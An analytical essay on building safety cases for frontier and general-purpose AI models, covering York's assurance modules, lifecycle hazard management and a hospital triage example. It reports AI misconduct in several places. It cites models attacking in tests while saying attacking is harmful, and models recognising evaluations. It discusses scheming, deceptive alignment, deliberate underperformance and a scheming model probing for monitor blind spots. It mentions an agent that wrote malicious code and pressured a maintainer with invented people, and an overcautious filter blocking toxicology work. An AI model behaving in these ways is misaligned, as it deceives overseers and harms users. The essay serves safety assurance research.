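The test also showed that a model's answers about an action can be poor evidence of whether it will take that action. When the institute asked about the attack separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. A developer who relied on such questions would have been reassured about a model that went on to attack. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be real or may be partly an effect of the test.

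This matters for the misuse case, which needs behaviour in tests to represent behaviour in use. Part of its support for that claim in 2025 was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would now need new evidence for that. Anthropic had already changed its assessment in September 2026, when it cited greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Fable 5.1 as "low" instead of "very low".

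### What the list of capabilities can miss

York's general-purpose module contains an argument for each capability, so GPG1 depends on the list of capabilities being complete. The system module requires an argument that its list of hazardous scenarios is complete. Habli and colleagues' explanation of the general-purpose module includes no such requirement for capabilities, although the need is greater. Engineers know what a brake is for, but developers find out much of what a model can do only after they have trained it, and testers may fail to elicit an ability that a user later discovers.

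A developer would probably start from company policies such as those METR compared, which focus on severe harm and mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. The developer can legitimately limit its claim by defining unacceptable outcomes to include only catastrophes, but a hospital reading GPG1 needs to know about that limit.

A better approach is for the developer to list the outcomes in GPC3, work out which abilities each would require, and compare those abilities with what testers have found. The developer would also need a rule for reopening the case when somebody finds a new ability. This doesn't prove that the list is complete, but it gives a reviewer something specific to challenge.

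Capabilities can also be more dangerous in combination. The July agent wrote malicious code and used invented people to pressure a maintainer. Suppose a developer had judged that the code was too weak to get past a careful maintainer, and that the agent's ability to manipulate people would cause nothing worse than annoyance. Each judgment might be reasonable, but the two abilities together could get malicious code into software that many people use.

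Checking every combination of capabilities soon becomes impractical, since ten capabilities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A team could instead start with the unacceptable outcomes and look for combinations that would produce them, much as aircraft engineers look for combinations of failures that could bring down a plane. York's pattern could accommodate this if the team entered a dangerous combination as a separate capability, but the pattern doesn't prompt them to do so.

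The risks from separate capabilities also add up. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period of deployment. If a developer showed only that each of ten capabilities carried a risk below 0.1%, the total could be close to 1%. The developer needs to set a limit for the whole model first and then divide it among the capabilities.

### How much evidence is enough?

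The BIG paper's principle of proportion doesn't give the developer a number. A benchmark can, but the number may mean less than it seems to. If a model refused all 300 requests in a test, the developer could be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 1% of similar requests. That estimate assumes requests are chosen at random, but attackers keep trying different wordings and share the ones that work.

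Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency and the University of Ottawa, tried to make the standard of evidence more explicit in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies and found that claims of being "no worse" than another system often did not set a threshold or establish whether the other system was safe. Many cases left out how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

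In response, they propose templates built from types of claim, argument and evidence. The closest matches with York's module are as follows:

| York's option | Closest claim type in Lee and colleagues | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Intrinsic limit on what the model can do | Proxy tasks, with serious attempts to draw the ability out |
| Trustworthy behaviour | Also an intrinsic limit, through refusal | Attacks on the model with external filters switched off |
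| External controls | Limit imposed by design, such as no internet access | Inspection of the control and attempts to get round it |
| None | At least as safe as a named comparator | The same tests on both systems |

The templates are more useful than York's module for planning evidence because a team using them has to state its comparator, its threshold, its criteria for good evidence and the changes that would require a new assessment. Lee and colleagues also include comparative claims, which York leaves out and developers are likely to want. For instance, SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities relative to earlier models, and no distinct step up. That finding could support a claim that the new model is about as safe as an earlier one, if its safeguards are as good and somebody has shown that the earlier model was safe enough.

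York's module, following Clymer and colleagues, treats a model's trained refusals as trustworthy behaviour. This is clearer than the approach of Lee and colleagues, who class refusals with things the model is incapable of doing. A model that refuses to explain how to evade DNA screening may still know how, and SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from which OpenAI had left out the biological safeguards. Calling refusal an inability would obscure whether someone could remove it.

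The worked example in the templates paper also shows how a threshold can go wrong. An Australian government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with a language model. On 200 synthetic tenders, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and human-AI pairs 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse. If these figures are shares of tenders, the difference is less than half a tender, so it can't show an improvement. The 5% tolerance appears to limit the inconsistency itself in some places, and the difference between the two arrangements in others. Under the second reading, the human-AI figure could have reached 8%, more than twice the human figure, and still passed.

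Agreement between reviewers is also a poor measure of safety, because two reviewers can agree on the wrong supplier. It was chosen because tenders have no definitive correct scores. Developers of frontier models are also tempted to measure what is available. A template can make them write down their reason for choosing a measure, but it can't ensure that the reason is good.

### Why there is no AMLAS for general-purpose models

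For general-purpose models, York offers a pattern for the finished argument but little guidance on how to build it. Habli and colleagues say that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has yet to be independently scrutinised.

AMLAS is hard to apply to general-purpose models because it relies on requirements from a known system and data suited to a known setting. A model trained on a large part of the internet for no particular use has neither. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) adds that developing these models can be too complex for established assurance methods to handle, which is also a problem for companies that buy the models.

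Even so, the misuse case suggests that a developer can use a staged method for one risk at a time. The developer sets a limit on added harm, then describes the safeguards, attacks them, estimates the remaining risk and writes the argument. The limit serves the same purpose as a system requirement in AMLAS. A developer could use the same method for cyberattacks, with a much shorter response time, and for harmful actions by the model itself. For the model's own actions, the developer would have to replace estimates of what attackers will do with evidence about how the model behaves.

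The misuse case begins with a trained model and leaves out most of the decisions that produced it, such as what data to use and when to stop training. AMLAS requires developers to justify such decisions even for a far less capable wildfire detector. Feakins and colleagues have since considered how a frontier safety case could cover them.

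## Extending the frontier model argument from design to retirement

Engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to years of decisions about its engines, wings and controls, as well as to the test flights that check those decisions. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues use a similar comparison to criticise safety cases for frontier models. They argue that most of these cases defend a finished model because its developers tested it and found nothing bad enough to stop the release. The reader learns little about whether anyone designed the model to be safe.

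All three authors work at York, including Habli, who led the BIG paper. They released their paper in March 2026, and a shorter version appeared in conference proceedings in July.

A record of how a model was designed matters because a test covers only what the testers tried. Suppose two models both refuse 300 requests for help with a pathogen. One developer removed the relevant papers from the training data, while the other left them in and trained the model to refuse. The test results are identical, but only the second model contains the knowledge, which somebody could access by removing the refusals.

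### Complaints about existing cases

Clymer and colleagues, whose building blocks York adapted for its general-purpose module, wrote about a "deployment window", a period for which the developer argues that its model is safe. They added that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about continuing training. Feakins and colleagues object that this separates stages that affect each other, and they say the same of the "pretraining safety case" in a 2025 paper by Hilton and colleagues at AISI. This is their strongest complaint, because the choice of training data affects which refusals the developer must train later and which users it can safely admit. A case that starts at release therefore takes many of the important decisions as given.

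Feakins and colleagues' other complaints are more mixed. One concerns a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to add to cyber risk. They say the template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

Whether this is a fault depends partly on the notation. The template uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence, an alternative to GSN. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that the "argument" in this notation is the reason a particular piece of evidence supports a claim. Leaving it out therefore creates a real gap. In GSN, a claim may rest directly on evidence, as the claim about the stair treads rested on the slip test. According to AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, each evaluation comes with an explanation of why it is sufficient,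 such as evidence that the testers guarded against a model deliberately underperforming. If that explanation exists but the diagram omits it, the fault is mainly in the presentation.

The rules for what counts as a hazard are also unclear. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues define a catastrophe as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but illustrate a limit on risk with an event that kills 1,000 people. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model with a misspecified goal, one that differs from what its developers intended. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it costs billions, and who decides.

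The quoted definitions from safety engineering partly answer this question. They treat severity as part of the risk rather than the hazard, so rainwater on the stairs is a hazard even if it never causes more than a bruise. A developer should therefore list the misspecified goal as a hazard before judging its severity. A list restricted to catastrophes would leave out small failures that might grow into large ones.

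The weakest complaint is about "risk cases", which Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to read alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, but don't give the reasons. They also say risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. A ministry could sensibly reject risk cases as a replacement and still learn something from reading the opposing argument.

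### From a hazard list to a risk owner

The alternative that Feakins and colleagues propose is ordinary safety management, starting before training and continuing until the model goes out of service:

1. Describe the system and its context, and identify the hazards.
2. Eliminate each hazard if possible.
3. Reduce the risk from the others, either by changing how the company develops or releases the model, or by limiting the harm, for example with restrictions on who can use it.
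4. Assign the residual risk to an owner, who accepts it or pays for more controls.
5. Keep a hazard log, with actions for every risk that is still unacceptable.
6. Use these records to argue that the controls in development, at deployment and afterwards are sufficient.

They sketch the middle steps for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model can help with these because its training data discuss them, and elimination fails because there is too much data to remove every trace. The developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers, which discourages harmful answers but leaves some risk of jailbreaks. The developer then adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model a written safety specification and trains it to reason about the specification before answering. Finally, the owner may accept that training on human ratings increases sycophancy, the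 tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The last step is incomplete. Sycophancy is a side effect of one of the controls, so the team should log it as a new hazard. The original hazard also leaves a residual risk that somebody still gets help with a weapon, and the sketch includes no estimate of that risk for an owner to accept.

Feakins and colleagues also see a use for something like safety integrity levels. In other industries, engineers assess a risk, derive a target level from it and work out how much a safety measure must reduce the risk. Frontier companies have their own levels for capabilities and safeguards, but these are based on voluntary commitments, and there is no industry standard for them.

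### The case study

Feakins and colleagues turn the procedure into a GSN diagram. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated context, such as a public service or part of a transport network. A team using the diagram supports this claim by addressing each event on a list of hazardous events, and must justify its confidence that the list is complete. This requirement improves on York's general-purpose module, for which the BIG paper sets none.

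The diagram develops two hazards. One is CBRN output. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing to hide different aims. Each has claims about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and these are some of the more specific claims below them:

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN output | Steps before training limit what the model can produce | Filtered data led to X% fewer harmful outputs than from earlier models |
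| CBRN output | Written rules and oversight limit it further | Red-teamers needed more than X hours to find a jailbreak |
| CBRN output | Monitoring after release detects it | Monitoring achieved an X% "control rate" |
| Deceptive alignment | Training made the model's stated reasoning more faithful | Faithfulness rose by X% |
| Deceptive alignment | Study of the model's internals shows when it is aware of a test | Under X% of examples showed awareness |
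| Deceptive alignment | Monitoring after release detects unfaithful reasoning | Monitoring was X% accurate compared with human reviewers |

The blanks are in the original, which is reasonable for an illustration, but a developer would have to fill nearly all of them by testing or monitoring a trained model. Nobody can calculate from a filtered dataset how much a model will know about pathogens, in the way that an aircraft engineer can calculate from a drawing roughly how much load a wing will bear. The developer has to train the model and find out. Evidence about design therefore still depends on much the same tests as a case written at release.

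The complaint about the cyber template also applies here, because the lowest claims in the diagram rest directly on evidence. GSN allows this, but a reviewer would still want an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. For example, if an earlier model was dangerous, the reviewer would want to know why X% fewer harmful outputs would be enough.

Another weakness is that results from deliberative alignment, which is a way of training the model itself, appear to support a claim about oversight by another model. The measure of test awareness may also be hard to keep low. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified when it was in an alignment evaluation.

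### What a fall in scheming from 10% to 1% can support

Feakins and colleagues cite one real result on deception. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues call this an implicit argument for risk reduction and suggest that the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

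The result supports the claim that this training made scheming at least ten times rarer in the tests. It doesn't give the probability that the model will scheme in use, because the testers chose the scenarios. Ordinary tasks may include far fewer situations that prompt scheming. But a company may run a million tasks a day, and if the model schemed in one in 10,000 of them, there would be 100 incidents a day. The owner can't decide whether to accept "under 1%" without knowing how often the model will face such situations and how much damage it could do.

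A model that had learned to recognise the tests could also score under 1%. In July 2026, Apollo Research noted that visible misbehaviour was falling in frontier models, and asked whether the models were becoming aligned or just getting better at doing whatever they believed their grader rewarded.

Suppose, for example, that an honest model always passes the tests, and that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance its model is a schemer. If a schemer would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If a schemer would recognise the tests and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9%.

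Testers may disagree about what they have seen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, discussed long passages of model reasoning with phrases such as "synergy customizing illusions". It is hard to tell from such passages whether the model schemed.

In the case study, the result could therefore support a modest claim about the effect of one training method in specified tests, but the higher-level claim that the risk of deceptive alignment is "sufficiently controlled" needs much more support.

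### A tiny chance of unlimited harm

Some outcomes are so bad that it is hard to put them into a risk assessment at all. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a release carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Their answer is to apply ALARP. (The July version leaves out the remark about infinite severity but keeps the description of ALARP.)

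ALARP can't solve the problem if the severity really is infinite. The rule for the wet staircase was to act unless the cost *C* is greater than *kB*, where *B* is the value of the harm prevented. Here *B* is the reduction in probability multiplied by the severity *S*:

*B* = Δ*p* × *S*

If *S* is infinite, any reduction in probability makes *B* infinite, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The owner would have to keep adding controls forever. The owner also couldn't choose between two controls, because both would have infinite value.

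With a finite *S*, the calculation works, but the answer is very sensitive to how much the control is assumed to lower the probability. Suppose the outcome is the death of eight billion people, and the owner values each death prevented at £2 million. Then *S* is £16 quadrillion, and a control that lowers the probability by one in a million is worth £16 billion, while one that lowers it by one in a billion is worth £16 million. Nobody can tell these two reductions apart by testing. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

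It makes more sense to start with an upper limit on risk. Buhl and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which some risks are unacceptable, some are acceptable without further action, and ALARP applies in between. Their example of an unacceptable risk is an event that kills 1,000 people or more and has at least a one in ten million chance of happening each year. A limit like this removes the need to multiply anything by infinity. The developer still has to show that the model meets the limit, and showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event.

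ALARP also doesn't settle who may accept the risk. Feakins and colleagues give the final decision to the owner, though they also say that affected parties, such as regulators, users and developers, need to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. Letting the owner decide is normal for a factory, but it is much harder to justify when the owner is a company executive and everyone alive is at risk.

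### How fair is the criticism?

Some of the researchers whom York criticises had already recommended evidence from the whole life of a model. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to build the case during design and training, so that safety is not "tagged on at the end". They recommend that developers sketch the argument early, use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, keep records and update the case after release. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give the example of engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing from a bank. The engineers could consult a safety case that the company develops alongside the model.

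Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both groups' work but say it lacks detail. They also say Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. York's view is more convincing, because a company needs people to report problems even more when its model is dangerous. AISI's cyber template is consistent with this, since AISI says a full case for a current system would also cover safety culture and staff training.

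The criticism applies more to the worked examples than to the stated aims. The evidence in Buhl and colleagues' sketch consists of a report on risks, expert consultation, evaluations, red-teaming and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. A developer could produce all of this without explaining any design decisions.

Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Buhl and colleagues about what a safety case should establish. Feakins and colleagues want a case to argue that a system is safe because its developers made careful decisions throughout. Buhl and colleagues insist that a case must ultimately be about outcomes, because a developer can follow a good process and still produce an unsafe system. Buhl and colleagues are right about the top claim, and the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case supports their view. Evidence about design belongs lower in the argument,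 where it can support claims that tests alone can't establish. Buhl and colleagues expect such evidence to matter more as models learn to change their behaviour during evaluations.

### Motives and adversaries

Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, doubts that safety cases should be the main focus. He doesn't expect companies to make serious cases that deal with the risks he worries about most, and he thinks a company would very likely go ahead without a good case. He also says that having to argue that a model is safe would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, who would be under pressure to make the company look good. He would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, with outside experts to review it.

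One objection is that this is too lenient on developers, who should have to prove safety before they proceed. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects that an emphasis on safety cases will mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults won't be enough to stop a release. He would still allow a company to include an attempted safety case in the report, along with criticism of it.

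Feakins and colleagues take this as support for their own view. They say that safety engineers have long complained of "paper safety", and that a proper case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. This answers only part of the objection. Starting a hazard log before training makes it harder to choose the hazards to suit the results, but a team that has spent two years building an argument for a model may be even less willing to abandon it.

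Anthropic now publishes something close to what Greenblatt wanted. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, reports that the company's first risk report is 104 pages long and informs release decisions but doesn't automatically determine them. Such a report can still be as selective as a safety case. The commentary finds some risks conspicuously missing and proposes a section on "Risks Not Considered".

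Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, has questioned the engineering comparison itself. Safety engineers mostly deal with complicated machines made of parts they understand, whereas an AI agent may be a fairly simple system built around one part that nobody understands. With AI, the main dangers come from an adversary, either a user or the model. On this view, a capable model is more like an employee who may be working against the company than like an aircraft.

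This affects the calculations as well as the comparison. A safety case may multiply failure rates, as with the drone whose monitor missed one dangerous command in 100. A faulty stabiliser's commands don't depend on what the monitor misses, but a scheming model could search for the one command in 100 that the monitor would miss. The failures would then no longer be independent, and the monitor might provide almost no protection.

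Companies limit what each employee can access, keep records and require a second person to approve large payments, rather than relying on character alone. York's procedure can include such controls, but the case study's claims about deceptive alignment concern training, the model's internals, oversight and monitoring. A developer who took Shlegeris's objection seriously would add a claim about which accounts, tools and data the model can access if all of these fail.

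### The same gap in the BIG template

Habli and colleagues describe safety cases as a way to assure a system from development to decommissioning, and Feakins and colleagues cite the BIG paper to support that approach. Yet the paper's general-purpose module is open to much the same criticism as the safety cases that Feakins and colleagues attack. In the module, the developer argues from capabilities and outcomes, with evidence particularly from evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming. An audit could examine how the company trained the model, but the module doesn't require this.

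The omission is understandable because much of the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher would also help an attacker, so a developer can't simply design it out, and many capabilities become apparent only after training. But a developer can explain what it removed from the data, what each stage of training was supposed to change and why it continued after a worrying result. The case study's stages would fit under each capability in York's module. Outsiders would need access to check the record, and Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that third-party assessments of training runs should become a standard part of frontier AI safety.

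The safety case needs a separate claim about retirement, which neither the general-purpose module nor the case study includes. After a company withdraws a model, it still has to protect or delete the weights, and customers may depend on products built around the model. If the company has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model. It would have to argue before publication that the model will remain safe enough for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

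## Using another company's general-purpose model in a safety-critical system

A company that builds a safety-critical product on another company's model has to accept the supplier's decisions, including when to change or withdraw the model. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read patients' messages after surgery and pick out the urgent ones. The model is closed, so the hospital can only send it requests and read the answers. Staff can't inspect the training data or find out why the supplier made its design choices. If the supplier updates the model without telling anyone, staff may notice only when the answers change.

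In *What's Your Context*, written for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Feakins and colleagues address organisations that use another company's general-purpose model in a safety-critical system. Their examples of general-purpose AI already in such systems include clinical conversational assistants and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions in real time. They appraise existing safety methods for general-purpose models, restate the open problems, and build on the BIG argument to set out upstream and downstream considerations for companies that integrate closed models.

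### Who can write which module

The four modules of the BIG argument give the hospital and the supplier a way to divide the work:

| Module | Who can write it | What the hospital needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | The hospital, with patients and staff | How the supplier chose its training data, and which groups the model serves less well |
| AI system safety | The hospital | Known ways in which the model fails, and how often |
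| Purpose-specific model | The hospital, or both if the supplier carries out the fine-tuning | What the fine-tuning changed, and in which version |
| General-purpose model | Mainly the supplier | The argument itself, or enough evidence to write a weaker one |

The ethics module depends on the supplier too, because Habli and colleagues extend its transparency argument to the supply chain. A hospital can't explain by itself how the supplier chose the training data for a closed model. If the supplier won't help, the honest course is to leave the claim undeveloped.

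The hospital can write a limited version of the general-purpose module by testing the model from outside. For example, it could claim that one version with fixed instructions sorted 5,000 past messages acceptably. This result is little evidence of how the model would handle messages unlike those 5,000, or of how the next version would perform.

A safeguard that the supplier considers a success may be a hazard for the hospital. A filter like the one on Claude Fable 5, which blocked dual-use work in toxicology, may be sensible for a public chatbot, but in an emergency department it could block a doctor's question about a poisoned child. The hospital's hazard list therefore needs to include refusals.

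Feakins and colleagues objected to splitting a safety case even between stages at one developer. Splitting it between two companies adds the risk that each will assume the other has dealt with a problem. The hospital has to look for such gaps because it decides whether to use the system on patients.

### Why one analysis won't serve every customer

If a supplier analyses its model once and sends every customer the same report, the report may miss dangers that depend on the customer's system. Even with the flat electric motor that McDermid and colleagues describe, the same fault can have different effects in different cars. If a motor driving one wheel suddenly stopped, the car might pull to one side, but if one motor drove the whole rear axle, its failure would be more likely to leave the car short of power. The motor's supplier can't say how dangerous a sudden stop is without knowing the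 car's layout, steering and brakes.

The supplier can deal with this by stating its assumptions, for instance that the car has one motor per wheel and can compensate within a given time if a motor stops. A carmaker with a different layout then knows that the analysis doesn't apply. This works when there are only a few layouts, but not for a language model, because nobody can list all its uses.

McDermid and colleagues suggest a less ambitious approach, with guidance on how and why a general-purpose model can deviate from what its users intended. The supplier and the hospital would then each analyse the part they know about. The supplier might report that the model sometimes drops a detail from a long document, and which conditions make this more likely. The hospital would work out what happens if the missing detail is a patient's chest pain.

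### The missing component safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers of frontier models do not supply component safety cases that their customers could use. Over 12 weeks, four of the researchers played the staff of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. The team chose Gemini 2.5 because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

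They could not reuse the case, for three reasons. It covered only deployment inside Google, where the developer could make assumptions about its own oversight. It concerned severe harm, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The case also had unresolved objections, including some that its own writers had identified.

The assumption about oversight is the most damaging. A case that relies on Google's staff and monitoring is an argument about control, although it was presented as an argument about inability. RobotCorp does not get that staff or monitoring when it buys the model.

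The team therefore had to write its own case, and couldn't make one for the agent as first proposed. It limited the agent to the product development team and added ways to check the code and to keep the robots safe if harmful code got through. Even then, the team changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls. The finished draft covers one configuration for three months. If the supplier replaces the model, the agent can't add code to the product until RobotCorp has validated the new version.

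RobotCorp is fictional and the team examined only one developer's case, so the trial can't show how often real customers run into these problems. But the first two reasons should apply to most cases that a developer writes for its own use, because few customers have a frontier company's oversight or could tolerate a billion-dollar loss. Barrett and colleagues add that a true inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to customers but will probably no longer be possible for the most capable models. A case that the model is aligned, and so safe wherever it is deployed, would also help, but they know of none.

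### What to ask the supplier

Barrett and colleagues recommend that suppliers provide conditions of use, an analysis of failures, and test results tied to an identified configuration. Component suppliers in other industries already state conditions of use, in the safety manual under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and in the "safety application conditions" of the railway standard EN 50129. A hospital using one model to check another should also ask for notice of changes and information about any training the two models share.

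| Request | What it might say about the message sorter | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | The supplier has not tested messages that mix two languages | Send those messages straight to a nurse |
| Failure analysis | The model is more likely to miss a symptom near the end of a long message | Test for this, and assume there are failures the tests did not find |
| Test results for a known version | Scores with the date, settings and filters | Give the published scores little weight |
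| Notice of changes | A version that will stay fixed until a stated date | Run known test messages every day and keep a way to switch the sorter off |
| Shared training | Whether the checking model learned from the sorter's answers | Claim no independence between the two |

A single hospital has little power to make a frontier AI company answer its questions. It could join with other hospitals, or use a model with downloadable weights, which at least lets it keep one version for as long as it likes. The training data for such a model may still be secret.

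The hospital has a lot of work to do itself in any case. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, compares this work to building custom software rather than using a vendor's program. The organisation has to foresee likely failures, build a wider system that prevents or catches them, and monitor whether that system works. Alexander warns that a use which seemed to work well as a prototype may prove unviable.

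### Failures with a shared cause

A second model can check the first model's answers for mistakes, but both may be defeated by a common cause failure, in which one flaw or event disables several parts that engineers expected to work independently. If the parts also fail in the same way, as two identical pumps might both overheat on a hot day, engineers call it a common mode failure. A particular risk, such as a bursting aircraft engine, can disable parts of different designs because they are in its path.

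A power cut at the supplier's data centre would stop both the hospital's message sorter and a checker that runs there, but staff would soon notice. McDermid and colleagues identify shared training data as another possible common cause of failure, which matters when one AI checks another. If both models learned from text in which people rarely describe a blood clot as "a bit of a tight calf", both may label a message containing that phrase as routine, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the label is correct.

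### An AI judge in an anaesthetic clinic

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through a hospital example in which one model judges others. The example concerns anaesthetic risk before an operation, though the paper also mentions triage afterwards as a possible use. A patient who once had bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, may have sensitive lungs for life. Anaesthetists routinely give patients extra oxygen, which can scar these patients' lungs, and many of the reported cases were fatal. The warning about bleomycin may be one of many flags in a long electronic record.

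In the design, each AI agent has a written profile for its role. A surgeon agent proposes an operation. An anaesthetist agent reads the patient's record, writes a summary of the risks and chooses which specialist agents to consult, such as a cardiologist or a kidney specialist. Each specialist agent writes its own summary and copies supporting passages from the record. An adjudicator agent then compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100:

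| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists | 30% |
| Critical items, such as a potassium level that should delay surgery | 30% |
| Correct and specific statements | 20% |
| Agreement on which risks matter most | 10% |
| Agreement on what to do | 10% |

A score of 90 or more is "high" and 70 to 89 is "medium". If the anaesthetist agent misses one major critical item, it can earn at most 40% of the marks for critical items. Its overall score is also capped at 69, which is "low", and a human is asked to review the case.

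Suppose bleomycin is on the list of critical items. The specialist agent finds ten risks, and the anaesthetist agent finds all of them except bleomycin. If everything else is perfect, the summary would score 27 + 12 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 79 without the cap, a reassuring "medium". The cap lowers the score to 69, so a person looks at the record. But if the specialist agent also misses bleomycin, the two summaries contain the same nine risks and the score is 100. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that an error made by both agents would go undetected.

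The order of the steps is another weakness. Because the anaesthetist agent chooses the specialists, it may never consult the lung specialist if it overlooks a lung problem. It would be safer to choose the specialists by a fixed rule, or to consult all of them every time.

Clegg and colleagues report observations about the judge but no error rates, because error rates depend on the model and the study's purpose was to examine what evidence a safety argument could use. According to its output, the language model calculated the first measure by dividing the number of matched risks by the total, but the prompt it had written for the task did not contain that formula. The prompt also instructed the judge to "penalise" inaccuracies without specifying by how much. An anaesthetist summary used the abbreviation SpO₂ in place of "arterial oxygen saturation", and nobody could guarantee that the judge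 would always treat the two as the same.

Clegg and colleagues recommend using explicit definitions and having ordinary software do the calculations. This would make the arithmetic reliable, but the software would still depend on a language model to decide whether two differently worded risks match, and it couldn't count a risk that no agent had found.

### Twenty missed messages or 200

The hospital's message sorter has the same problem on a larger scale. In an illustrative case, the sorter reads 10,000 urgent messages and misses 2% of them, or 200. A second model checks all the messages and misses 10% of the urgent ones. If the failures are independent, the checker also misses 10% of those 200, so 20 urgent messages get past both models.

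However, the checker misses 1,000 of the 10,000 urgent messages. If both models share a weakness, such as failing to recognise understatement, those 1,000 could include all 200 that the sorter misses, and the checker's overall miss rate would still be 10%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far language models used as judges make the same errors. In their main set of ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21. To see what this would mean for the hospital, let *a* and *b* be the two miss rates and *ρ* the correlation between misses. The chance that both models miss a message is:

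*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

| Relationship between the failures | Urgent messages that both miss, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 20 |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 108 |
| Highest possible correlation, about 0.43 | 200 |

If the hospital could tolerate 50 missed messages, a team that assumed independence would approve the system, while a team that used a correlation of 0.21 would reject it. The judges in the study were not sorting patients' messages, so the hospital shouldn't adopt 0.21 as its own estimate, but the example shows that even a small correlation can invalidate a calculation that assumes independence.

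Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found that their ten judges gave about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for this equivalent number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. With the same correlation, 100 judges would give less information than five independent ones.

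A checker bought from another company may make many of the same errors as the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models from different providers make correlated errors. It also reports that language models' errors correlate with those of a different kind of judge, called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper can't separate the possible causes, which include shared training and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers. Using a different supplier may still reduce the correlation, but the hospital has to measure whether it does.

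### Where the independence claim belongs

The claim that the checker catches the sorter's mistakes belongs in the AI System Safety Argument, where Habli and colleagues place redundancy, diversity and monitoring. A module about only one model can't support it, because the claim is about both. The evidence includes each model's miss rate, from the purpose-specific modules, and whatever the suppliers will reveal about shared data or a shared base model, from the general-purpose modules.

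It is better to leave the word "independent" out of the claim. The hospital could instead claim that "the checker finds at least 90% of the urgent messages that the sorter misses". The calculation requires this percentage, and a team can measure it without knowing how either supplier trained its model.

Measuring this rate takes many messages. If clinicians label 1,000 urgent ones, the sorter will miss about 20. If the checker also misses two of those 20, the estimated rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. At 32%, both models would miss 64 in 10,000 urgent messages. The hospital could pool results with other hospitals that use the same versions and settings. It could also write difficult test messages, though these would be more useful for finding shared weaknesses than for estimating a rate.

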